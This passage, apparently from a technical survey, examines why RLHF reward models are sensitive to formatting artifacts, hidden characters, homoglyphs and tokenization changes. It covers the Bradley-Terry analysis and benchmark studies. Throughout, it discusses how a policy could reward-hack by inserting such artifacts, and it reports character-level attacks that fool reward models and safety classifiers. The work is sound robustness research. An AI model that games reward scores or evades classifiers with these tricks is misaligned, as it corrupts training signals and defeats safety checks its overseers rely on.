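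Stored IDs can themselves cause a mismatch. Suppose the agent software re-encoded "T" and "he" as "The" when it built the next prompt, and the policy generated its next response from that prompt. If the trainer then restores "T" and "he", it evaluates the response in a context the policy did not have. He and colleagues therefore join two turns only if their token IDs match exactly, and otherwise start a new training sample. In their coding-agent runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample, though summaries and helper agents also caused breaks.

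Identical tokens can still receive different probabilities in generation and training. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Small numerical differences can send a token to experts 2 and 7 during generation but to 2 and 8 during training. Because the tokens are the same, their two probabilities can be compared and the mismatch reduced by reweighting, which TRL does by default when vLLM generates the responses.

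Token-in, token-out also does not change the reward model's input. TRL's trainer keeps the sampled token IDs when an agent calls tools, but it still passes text to the reward model, including any extra spaces and hidden characters that the template and decoder do not remove. If a zero-width space raised the score, a trainer with the exact IDs would reinforce the token that produced the space.

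## Why preference training leaves reward models sensitive to formatting

Extra spaces and hidden characters often reach the reward model and change its input tokens. Even training on tens of thousands of human choices may not teach the model to ignore a stray space. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so it corrects a reaction to an artifact only if some training pairs contain responses that differ in that artifact, and only as far as the annotators' choices contradict the reaction.

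### A reward model with one artifact

Take a reward model that scores each response as q + b·a. Here q is the model's estimate of quality, a is 1 if the response contains some artifact (a doubled space, say) and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the weight that training gives to the artifact. The score difference between winner and loser is

(q_w − q_l) + b(a_w − a_l).

In the simplest case, the two responses in every pair are equally good and exactly one has the artifact. The model then predicts that the response with the artifact will win with probability σ(b). If it actually wins a share p of the pairs, the average loss is

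L(b) = −p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log σ(−b).

The slope of this loss is σ(b) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(b) = p, which gives b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the response with the artifact wins 60% of the time, the artifact's weight is b = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. More data of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. Although annotators chose the response with the artifact only 60% of the time, a model with any positive b scores it higher every time the two responses are otherwise equal. A policy trained on that score could then add the artifact to every response.

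If the response with the artifact wins half the time, the artifact's learned weight b is close to zero on average, with some random error. The curvature of the loss at b = 0 is 1/4 per pair, so the standard error is 1/√(n/4) = 2/√n, where n is the number of pairs in which exactly one response has the artifact. The standard error is 0.02 when n is 10,000 and 0.1 when n is 400. A dataset of 80,000 pairs may have only 400 such pairs for a rare character.

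When both responses in a pair have the artifact, or neither does, a_w − a_l is zero and the weight b drops out of the loss, so b = 5 fits those pairs exactly as well as b = 0.

| Artifact in the training pairs | Fitted weight b |
|---|---|
| In one response, which wins 60% of the time | about 0.405 |
| In one response, which wins 50% of the time | near 0, with a standard error of 2/√n |
| In one response, which wins 40% of the time | about −0.405 |
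| Equally in both responses | any value fits |
| In no response | any value fits |

In this toy model, a developer could settle the last two cases by adding a small penalty on large weights, which would pull b to zero. A neural network has no separate weight for a zero-width space that such a penalty could remove. Its response to the character depends on embeddings and layers that it also uses for all other text, and pretraining set most of their values.

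### When the artifact accompanies quality

Real pairs also differ in quality, and an artifact can gain weight just by appearing more often in the better answers. Suppose annotators ignore the artifact and always choose the better answer, which has the artifact in 80% of pairs. If the reward model doesn't measure quality, the artifact still helps predict the annotators' choices, and the same formula gives it a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. As the model gets better at measuring quality, the artifact adds less to its predictions.

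Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a general version of this. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model but uses a loss of the same form. For a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of features, and for small score differences, training settles where

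Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here θ is the change in the weights from the reference policy, μ is the average difference in each feature between winner and loser, Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because winners have more of it on average or because it varies together with quality. The second can happen even when the feature is equally common in winners and losers.

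Under their theorem, such a feature "generically" gets a nonzero weight, except when the two effects cancel. This happens if annotators choose on quality alone, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the features capture that quality completely. Reward models rarely measure quality that well, so the exception offers little protection in practice.

Moya and colleagues trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size were correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs where this correlation held, 74% where it was absent, and 64% where it was reversed. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% even as the training set grew.

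In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested a cue closer to a formatting artifact by inserting different numbers of one emoji into pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and in training it usually had more emojis. When the test pairs reversed that pattern, a small Llama model preferred the safe answer only 59.3% of the time, even though its training data included 500 randomly chosen examples meant to correct its reliance on emoji count. In both studies the researchers planted the correlation, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how strong it is in ordinary preference data.

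### How real preference data acquire artifacts

The two responses in a pair often come from different models with different formatting habits. If the stronger model wins 60% of comparisons and always ends its answers with a newline, while the other model never does, then the answer ending in a newline is preferred 60% of the time.

Software can create similar patterns after the answers are written. Text copied from a web page may contain no-break spaces that text from a model's API doesn't. A cleaning script might strip trailing spaces or flatten code indentation in one source but not another. Any such step that affects preferred and rejected answers unequally makes the artifact somewhat predictive of which answer was preferred. None of the works discussed here measured how often export or cleaning steps do this, so their importance is uncertain.

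*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) assumes that correlations like the one between formatting and reward can change with the annotators or the model that writes the answers, while the link between real quality and reward stays the same. Standard training objectives do not explicitly require a reward model to separate these two relationships.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which many leading open reward models are trained on. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon. A reward model with a single feature would learn the log-odds of each rate as its weight, about 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon, but only if the responses were otherwise equal. They were not,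 and annotators may have chosen responses with lists partly because better answers used them.

Cleaning every training response in the same way removes accidental correlations between formatting and preference labels, but it also removes the examples that could teach the reward model to ignore formatting. If the model has never compared text with and without a zero-width space, it hasn't been trained to score the two alike. Cleaning the training data therefore solves the problem only if the same cleaning runs on whatever the model scores later.

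### Swapping the answer format

In the mathematics subset of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the formatting accidentally reveals which answers are correct. Every correct answer puts the final result inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX typesetting command, while every wrong answer puts it under the heading "# Answer". A model could therefore score perfectly on this subset by preferring \boxed{}, without checking any mathematics.

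Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the solutions. The accuracy of one scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, fell from above 95% to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models they tested. The average drop was about 10 points. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Original formats | Swapped formats |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% |
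| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (a judge) | 95% | 80% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 91% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 94% | 95% |

The models still relied mostly on content. A model that judged by format alone would have fallen from 95% to about 5%. The swap reverses a ranking only when the better format adds more to the score than the better solution does, which happened in roughly a fifth of the pairs for the two worst-affected models. Scores also moved as expected, falling for correct answers that lost the box and rising for wrong answers that gained it.

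Wu and colleagues conclude that the models overfit to these answer formats. Their experiment shows that the preference exists, but the template is in the test data and they did not trace it to the models' training pairs. The preference could instead come from pretraining, since worked solutions in mathematical text often box the final answer. The formats are also visible, so the result is only indirect evidence about hidden characters. A reward model could learn to favor a hidden character in the same way if that character marked the winning responses as reliably as \boxed{} does here.

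### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

InternLM2-20B-reward and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored within about a point of each other before the swap and 22 points apart after it. A developer choosing between them could not have predicted this gap from the original scores.

Researchers call the underlying problem underspecification. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reward models trained on the same data behaving very differently when the inputs change. The data rule out scoring functions that rank the training pairs badly, but leave many that agree on ordinary text and disagree elsewhere. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) likewise says that limited preference data can't separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. In the one-feature example, models with b = 0.5 and b = −0.5 would get identical results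 on any benchmark that lacks the artifact, but one would reward a hidden character that the other penalizes.

InternLM and Skywork differ in their training data as well as their starting points, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) controlled for training data by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference pairs with identical settings. They then had each model score one-word answers, as in their earlier study. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 training pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training.

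About 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the difference between models built on Llama and Gemma, although models built on Qwen still differed from both at that size. Preference data presumably involve love and freedom far more often than zero-width spaces. If so, the starting model should influence reactions to hidden characters at least as much, but Christian and colleagues did not test such characters.

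*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, suggests that prefix bias comes mainly from preference training. It measured how prefixes shift a model's choice between two answers. Each base model had its own consistent pattern before preference training, but the patterns became similar afterwards. The two findings are compatible if training pushes models towards the same answer where the preference pairs contain a consistent signal and leaves the base model's tendencies in place elsewhere. If so, models trained on the same pairs should score lists similarly, because lists appear in many of the pairs, but could easily differ in how they score a character that appears in none.

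### When formatting should affect the score

A reward model that ignored all formatting would also be wrong. Python code needs its indentation to run correctly. Paragraph breaks make a long explanation easier to follow, and numbering steps helps readers carry them out.

People do prefer some kinds of formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models scored the answer with list formatting higher about as often as people preferred it, and differed from the human majority on only 12.6% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half of pairs. The researchers then retrained the models on examples in which the losing answer had the feature. Disagreement fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon but rose to 17.3% for lists, because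 the retraining had suppressed a preference that people shared.

Researchers can use the same method to decide which formatting a reward model should ignore, by changing only the formatting and checking whether people's preference changes. Moya and colleagues include this test in their definition of an irrelevant feature. A zero-width space in the middle of an English sentence is clearly irrelevant, but using a list often changes which response people prefer.

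Code needs a further check, because a reader may miss a change that matters to the computer. Replacing a Latin letter with its Cyrillic look-alike in one use of a variable name creates a different variable, and Python rejects a no-break space used as indentation. A reward model is right to lower its score for either edit. Other edits make code harder to read without changing what it does. Wu and colleagues shortened Python programs this way, by renaming variables and removing unnecessary whitespace, so a lower score for both programs in a pair would be reasonable.

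Preference labels alone are often not enough to tell whether a reward model has learned to reward formatting that readers like or formatting that a stronger model happens to use. If answers with blank lines between paragraphs win 60% of pairs that otherwise look equal, the fitted weight on blank lines is 0.405 in either case.

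## How text classifiers and language models react to changed tokens

When preference data rarely include an artifact, a reward model's reaction to it probably depends on the underlying language model. Researchers have tested text classifiers, and later many language models, on altered tokens. Both sets of results are relevant because a scalar reward model is a language model with a classifier's output layer.

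### Early tests on classifiers

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors and tested them on posts with added or deleted spaces, typos, or harmless extra words. All seven were vulnerable. Combining two of the changes completely defeated the detectors that used whole words as input, while those that used short runs of characters were more resistant.

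The word-based detectors replaced any word outside their vocabulary with an "unknown" token, and one of them had learned to treat that token as a sign of a harmless post. It correctly labelled 89% of a set of offensive but non-hateful posts as not hateful, far more than any other detector, but only because an average of over 40% of the words in each post were outside its vocabulary. The detector had learned to give weight to a side effect of tokenization, much as the one-feature reward model does with the artifact.

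Later work used changes that readers can't see. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) swapped letters for similar-looking ones, which substantially lowered the performance of leading models but had little or no effect on people. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) hid zero-width characters in hateful tweets and sent them to 12 commercial text services run by Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The characters affected 11 of the services, eight of them strongly. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) fooled classifiers with altered sentences that looked the same as the originals. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used the same method against fact-checking systems, explains that the altered words turn into unknown tokens or the wrong word pieces.

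Byte-level tokenizers don't produce unknown tokens, so some of this early evidence describes a failure that can't occur in most current reward models. Hidden characters still cause errors, though. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs make spam filters misclassify text messages, and that both survive transmission and look normal on Android and iOS phones. Small spelling changes can also flip the verdicts of safety classifiers. In the tests in *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), models with Unigram tokenizers resisted these changes, unlike models with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers.

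### The same text in different tokens

A hidden character changes both the text and the tokens. Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the tokens by moving the token boundaries without changing the text. They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, 11 of them multiple-choice and nine requiring a written answer. They either chose at random among all the tokenizations finer than the canonical one or made every character its own token. The table shows how much of its usual performance each model kept.

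| Model | Random splits, all benchmarks | Random splits, multiple choice | Random splits, written answers | Character-level, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 92.4% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 85.6% | 90.3% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 71.2% | 75.4% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order on ordinary text, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Results also varied widely between tasks. Random splits lowered Qwen-2.5's accuracy by one point on trivia questions, but on Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 55.6%.

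Performance generally declined as the tokens differed more from the canonical sequence. Zheng and colleagues varied this difference by making the tokenizer skip each merge with a probability between 10% and 90%, and measured it by how much longer the sequence became. A zero-width space inside one word adds perhaps two to four tokens, which lengthens a 200-token answer by 1% or 2%. If the trend holds for such small changes, one hidden character should lower performance by much less than the drops in the table.

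Unusual tokens can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1's tokenizer normally groups digits from the left, and with this grouping the model solved 36.5% of a set of sums with ten-digit numbers. It solved 70.2% when researchers grouped the digits from the right, so that the groups matched thousands and millions.

To find out where the robustness comes from, Zheng and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with the base models they started from. Given a prompt split into characters, base models mostly produced garbled text. Two simpler tests suggest that they had understood the prompt anyway:

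- When asked to repeat a word presented in unusual tokens, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%.
- When asked to pick out the misspelled word from a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that both the base and instruction-tuned models extract the meaning but process the text as misspelled. The base model continues in the same misspelled style, while instruction tuning trains a model to reply fluently however the question is written. In a further experiment with a smaller model, this fluency depended on a template separating the question from the answer. Without one, the share of common English words in the output fell from 79% to 7%.

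A scalar reward model inherits the base model's ability to recover meaning from changed tokens, but it outputs only a score, so learning to reply fluently doesn't protect it. The multiple-choice results are probably the better guide to its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models do better on written answers because they can draw on their own, normally tokenized output, which a reward model doesn't produce.

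### Languages other than English

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports similar tests in 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its usual performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. With character-level splits, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Llama's loss under random splits was about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured in English, though the two studies used different benchmarks.

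English was among the most stable languages, while Basque, Dutch and Hungarian had larger losses. Models were generally more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

Longer sequences might explain some of the drop in accuracy, so the study repeated its test of school science questions with splits that added no more than 5% to the length. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) or Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%), but it fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. The average loss over the 24 languages reported was about 2.8 percentage points, compared with at least 6.7 points for each of the three models under unrestricted random splits. The position of the token boundaries and the number of extra tokens therefore each affect accuracy. A developer who checked a reward model's robustness only in English could easily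 overestimate it for Hungarian.

### Changed characters and the choice of tokenizer

Most reward models score re-encoded text, so a change to the tokens that leaves the characters the same is lost before scoring. Tests that alter the characters are closer to what such a model would receive.

*TokSuite* trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers and asked them simple questions in altered text. Homoglyphs lowered accuracy in English by 11% on average, ranging from 3% to 28%. Zero-width characters lowered it by 24% in Farsi, whose script uses some of these characters to control how letters join, but had almost no average effect in Chinese. Letters in decorative Unicode styles lowered accuracy the most, by 53%. The exception was a model whose tokenizer converts them to ordinary letters, which lost only 11%.

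These figures are rough because the English part of the benchmark has 1,180 examples across 42 kinds of change, about 28 of each. A gap of a few percentage points between two tokenizers may come from a single example.

TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer overall. It limits the number of ways the same word can be tokenized, for instance by treating "hello" the same with and without a leading space. However, the model that used it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%. Making the model larger helped only a little. With the same tokenizer, the average drop was 26% for models with 300 million and one billion parameters and 22% for one with seven billion.

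In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, because the tokenizer had to split the surrounding word again, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. Different tokenizers split the damaged word differently, so models' reactions varied more for wrong characters than for missing words. Among nine models that turn sentences into vectors, the spread in reactions to wrong characters was 14.2%, but it fell to 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that each shared a tokenizer. Two reward models with different tokenizers might therefore react quite differently to the same homoglyph.

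The effect also depends on the kind of edit. Deleting words moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as replacing characters did, even when both edits changed the same number of tokens. This suggests that hidden characters may have less effect than the number of tokens they change would imply, since they don't remove any content.

### Why accuracy can hold while a score moves

Most of these studies measure accuracy, which can change only when an edit changes which option the model ranks highest. Suppose a classifier gives label A a probability of 90% before an edit and 70% after it. The classifier still picks A, so its accuracy stays the same, but the log-odds of A have fallen from 2.20 to 0.85. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds correspond to a difference in score.

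Tao and colleagues measured this kind of shift in 18 language models. They compared each model's next-token probabilities on clean text, P, with those on noisy text, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.69 when they have nothing in common. When each character had a 10% chance of being replaced, the divergence ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. That rate puts about two wrong characters in "The café opens at nine," which a reader would easily see. A single hidden character would presumably cause a smaller shift.

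One of the 18 models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a divergence of 0.285, about 41% of the maximum. After the researchers fine-tuned it to sort news articles into four topics, its accuracy was 67% both on clean text and with the same 10% noise. They did not report the divergence of the fine-tuned version, so the divergence and accuracy figures describe slightly different models. But when they trained the same model to label film reviews as positive or negative, the same noise lowered its accuracy from 90% to 79%.

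A reward model's ranking accuracy can hide shifts in the same way. If the better response leads by two points, an edit that lowers its score by one point leaves the ranking correct. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the scores themselves. Suppose a policy generates four equally good responses, and three score 2.0 while the fourth, which has an extra space, scores 2.1. The fourth is 0.075 above the average, so training makes it more likely. A shift this small might not change the result of a benchmark that counts correct rankings.

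One experiment in the multilingual study is closer to how a scalar reward model works. It represented each sentence by the final state of its last token, which is also the input to a reward model's linear layer, and used that state to find the sentence's translation among many candidates. Unusual splits reduced the number of correct matches for all three models. Gemma made the fewest correct matches and was especially sensitive to the splits, even though it had lost the least benchmark accuracy under random splits. Good task accuracy under changed splits is therefore weak evidence that the last token's final state changes little.

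The experiment still doesn't show how far a reward score would move, because preference training changes the last state and much of the movement may have little effect on the linear layer's output.

The direction of the shift is equally uncertain, because these studies mostly report the average damage from many edits, and some edits could raise the score even when the average effect is a loss. For example, if random edits changed a reward score by −0.2 on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of them would increase it. A policy that samples many responses could benefit from those edits.

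## Measurements on reward models that output a score

The broadest test of finished reward models is reWordBench. Wu and colleagues tested the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, using only the newest version from each model family. Seven were scalar models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three were judges, which did not score the two answers individually.

The test applies 28 transformations to RewardBench's pairs of better and worse answers. Only a few are formatting artifacts, while others paraphrase the text, encode the prompt in a cipher or wrap it in a jailbreak. The test mainly measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model scores the better answer higher, before and after each transformation.

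### Spaces, look-alike letters and typos

The table gives results for eight of the ten models. Each typo is a letter from a neighbouring key, and 30% of words contain one. The code column covers Python programs with shortened variable names and no unnecessary whitespace.

| Model | Spaces around punctuation | Homoglyphs | Typos | Shortened code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% → 88% | 90% → 51% | 90% → 82% | 96% → 89% |
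| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% → 91% | 90% → 59% | 91% → 87% | 93% → 91% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% → 86% | 84% → 60% | 85% → 84% | 86% → 85% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% → 69% | 75% → 55% | 75% → 81% | 70% → 73% |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 89% → 89% | 88% → 53% | 88% → 82% | 96% → 94% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 85% → 82% | 83% → 63% | 83% → 66% | 80% → 62% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (a judge) | 93% → 92% | 92% → 59% | 92% → 90% | 99% → 96% |
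| Self-taught-evaluator-70B (a judge) | 89% → 88% | 91% → 59% | 91% → 85% | 98% → 96% |

Adding spaces around punctuation lowered each model's accuracy by at most two points, allowing for rounding. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a one-point drop is a net change of at most 30 pairs. Putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and each response had a similarly small effect.

Homoglyphs were far more damaging, lowering accuracy by 20 to 39 points in these eight models, where guessing would score 50%. But the test provides little evidence about the effect of a single Cyrillic letter in an otherwise normal answer. Wu and colleagues altered the prompt as well as both responses, so the models had to interpret a damaged question too. They also give a replacement rate for typos but not for homoglyphs, and the texts may have contained a great many. A model that can barely recognize the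 words will rank responses badly whether or not homoglyphs themselves raise its scores.

Typos made QRM-Llama3.1-8B more accurate, and so did irrelevant text. When Wu and colleagues appended strings such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both answers, its accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Its errors on the original pairs must therefore depend partly on surface features that the added text disturbed.

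Such differences between models also change their ranking. The scalar model that was most accurate before transformation was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

A small drop in accuracy doesn't mean that an edit has a small effect on scores. Suppose an edit changes the better answer's score by d_w and the worse answer's by d_l. The gap between them becomes

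(r_w + d_w) − (r_l + d_l) = (r_w − r_l) + (d_w − d_l).

If extra spaces add 0.8 to both responses' scores, the gap and the ranking stay the same. But a policy in training can add the spaces to only one of its responses, which would then gain the full 0.8 over the others. Editing both responses is suitable for testing evaluators, but it cancels most of the score change that matters for reward hacking.

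Accuracy also reflects only the net effect of an edit. If an edit turns 5% of pairs from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one percentage point, although 9% of the rankings have changed.

Wu and colleagues charted the raw scores of the better and worse answers as well as accuracy. Some transformations that hardly affected accuracy still changed the scores drastically, which they warn could make reinforcement learning unstable. Swapping answer formats in mathematics problems was one of the clearest cases. They call their accuracy results a lower bound on the impact of this brittleness.

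The charts can also understate the changes. To compare models with different scales, Wu and colleagues used the sigmoid function to map scores to between 0 and 1, unless they were already in that range. A rise from 0 to 2 then appears as a change of 0.38, and a rise from 6 to 8 as a change of 0.002. A policy trained on the raw score would gain two points in both cases.

### A statistical test for small shifts

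*Reward Auditor* uses a more sensitive measure. For each pair i, it takes the model's predicted probability that the better answer wins, M_i = σ(r_w − r_l), and subtracts the same probability after the edit, M′_i. This registers shifts too small to change a ranking. The size of the effect is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

e = mean(M − M′) / sd(M − M′).

A sign-flip test checks whether an average fall in score could be due to chance. If the edit has no systematic effect, each fall could just as easily have been a rise of the same size. The test therefore flips the signs of the changes at random B times and counts the number of times, c, that the flipped data produce a test statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), so four such results in 999 rounds would give 0.005. A further correction limits false positives from testing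 many edits at once.

The study covered 26 models, most of them scalar, along with three judges and some models trained with DPO. On the chat portion of RM-Bench, another set of answer pairs, extra spaces around punctuation significantly lowered confidence in three of the 26:

- Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, with an effect of 0.247
- InternLM2-1.8B-reward, with 0.242
- Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.214.

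All three reached p < 0.01. If spaces had no effect on any model, 26 independent tests would have about a one-in-four chance of producing even one such result, so at least some of these effects are probably real. In ten of the other models, confidence rose slightly on average.

Typos had a significant effect on 11 models and an irrelevant web link on 13. Quotation marks and similar emphasis affected only two. Spacing was therefore among the mildest changes in this test, as it was in reWordBench.

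An effect of 0.25 means that the average fall was a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes, which makes it hard to convert into points of reward. The average fall would be one percentage point if the standard deviation was four points, and five if it was 20.

The design also differs from reward hacking because the spaces were added to the prompt, which the policy doesn't write, and the test detects only drops in confidence. An edit that raised both scores equally would again go undetected, because M depends on the difference between them.

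A second experiment linked these effects to training. The researchers chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies. The first trained on clean data, and the second on altered prompts with instructions that pushed its responses towards altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. That figure comes from ten models picked from the two ends of the scale, which tends to inflate a correlation. The altered training also combined many changes, including translation and longer answers, so it can't isolate the effect of spaces.

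### One word, with and without a space

Neither study took one response, changed it, and recorded the new score. Christian and colleagues came closer by scoring every token as a complete answer, including many words both with and without a leading space.

Their lists of the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for two small models include 17 of these pairs that can be compared. In 13, both tokens had the same score. In the other four, the scores differed by 1/32 or 1/16, apparently the smallest steps that the models' number format allows for scores of that size. The scores of all tokens in the Gemma-based model had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even a difference of 1/16 is less than 5% of a standard deviation.

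Capitalization made much more difference. The Llama-based model scored "love" at 2.281 and "Love" at 2.672, each with or without the space, and "LOVE" at 3.250. Changing "love" to "LOVE" raised the score by 0.97 points, about 60% of that model's standard deviation.

Spaced and unspaced versions probably agree slightly less than the lists suggest, because a pair appears only if both versions rank near the top or both near the bottom. The Llama-based model's highest-scoring answer, "freedom", appears once, with a score of 3.359. If the model's vocabulary has a second version that scored below 2.156, the list would have left it out. Christian and colleagues have published the complete scores, which could be used to check every pair in the vocabulary. However, those scores would show only how a space affects a one-word reply, where the model has little besides the first token to score.

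In the same rankings, GRM-Llama3-8B placed the end-of-text control token, which a reader would see as a blank reply, second among roughly 128,000 candidates, ahead of "LIFE", "love" and "happiness".

The cause is unknown. The token may have changed where the software read the score, as can happen when the end token doubles as padding, or the network itself may score that token highly. Either way, the reward model would have given a blank answer nearly its best score for this question. None of the other nine models had the token among its top 20.

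### Different scores for the same text

Anyone measuring a small shift in a score needs to know how much the score varies when the text stays the same. A user of RewardBench's software tested the same model on the same preference pairs and got an accuracy of 0.429 when the software processed one text at a time, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* traces the problem.

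The model was beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, and the data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs. In a rerun with the original settings, preferred and rejected answers scored about the same on average (2.64 and 2.72), while scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 3.2. Many pairs were presumably close to a tie, so a tiny numerical difference could change which answer scored higher.

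Such differences arise because processing several texts together changes the order and precision of the arithmetic. Interconnects found some of this variation in nearly all the models it examined and attributed most of it to the underlying model code, not to RewardBench. Faulty settings added to the variation. One model's tokenizer cut long texts at the end and did not restore the end token from which the classifier reads the score. Many published reward models also had the wrong number of outputs or ran with the wrong chat template.

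In the reruns with the original settings, accuracy rose from 0.431 at a batch size of one to 0.477 at five, a net gain of 45 pairs out of 985. This is puzzling because the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers barely changed, from −0.0865 to −0.0867, and ordinary rounding noise should flip about as many near-ties from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Exact ties could explain it. If cutting a long prompt removed both responses, the two inputs would be identical. Processed one at a time, they would get the same score, and software that requires the preferred response to score strictly higher would count the tie as an error. In a larger batch, noise would separate the scores, and about half of these pairs would count as correct. Interconnects does not test this explanation, but it reports that turning off truncation and moving the padding to the left together made the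 results more stable. With those changes and the right template, accuracy stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 across four batch sizes.

Interconnects' reruns offer little support for its proposal that models with a wider average gap should suffer less from noise. A strong model with a gap of 2.64 gained 1.1 points of accuracy between batch sizes of one and 20, and an older model with a gap of 0.82 gained 1.0. The effect of noise depends on how many pairs are very close to a tie, which the average gap doesn't show.

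A simpler check, scoring five copies of one text in a single batch, exposed a worse fault in a model based on DeBERTa. The copies scored −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the largest difference would imply a 68% preference for one copy over another. Interconnects attributes the differences to the library, which lacked a batching feature and did not warn users about it. A model that worked normally gave all five copies −1.1133.

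Interconnects concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results of this kind. Wu and colleagues found that extra spaces lowered accuracy by one or two points, which is no larger than that error. The drops are still unlikely to be pure noise, because all ten models lost accuracy and random errors should have raised it for some of them. But the ten models ranked the same pairs, so their results aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

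### Editing one response and leaving the other alone

To test directly whether an artifact is exploitable, a researcher would edit one response in a pair, leave the other unchanged, and compare the change in score with the normal score gap between good and bad answers. Three studies from 2026 use parts of this design.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models in two ways. In the first, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and counted any rise in its score as a success. In the second, they changed characters, words or tokens in the rejected response and counted a success only if it then outscored the preferred one. The simplest editing attack inserted, deleted and swapped characters or words. A search program tried 256 edited versions at each step, kept the best 16 and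 built on them for up to 512 steps, which allows about 131,000 trials per response.

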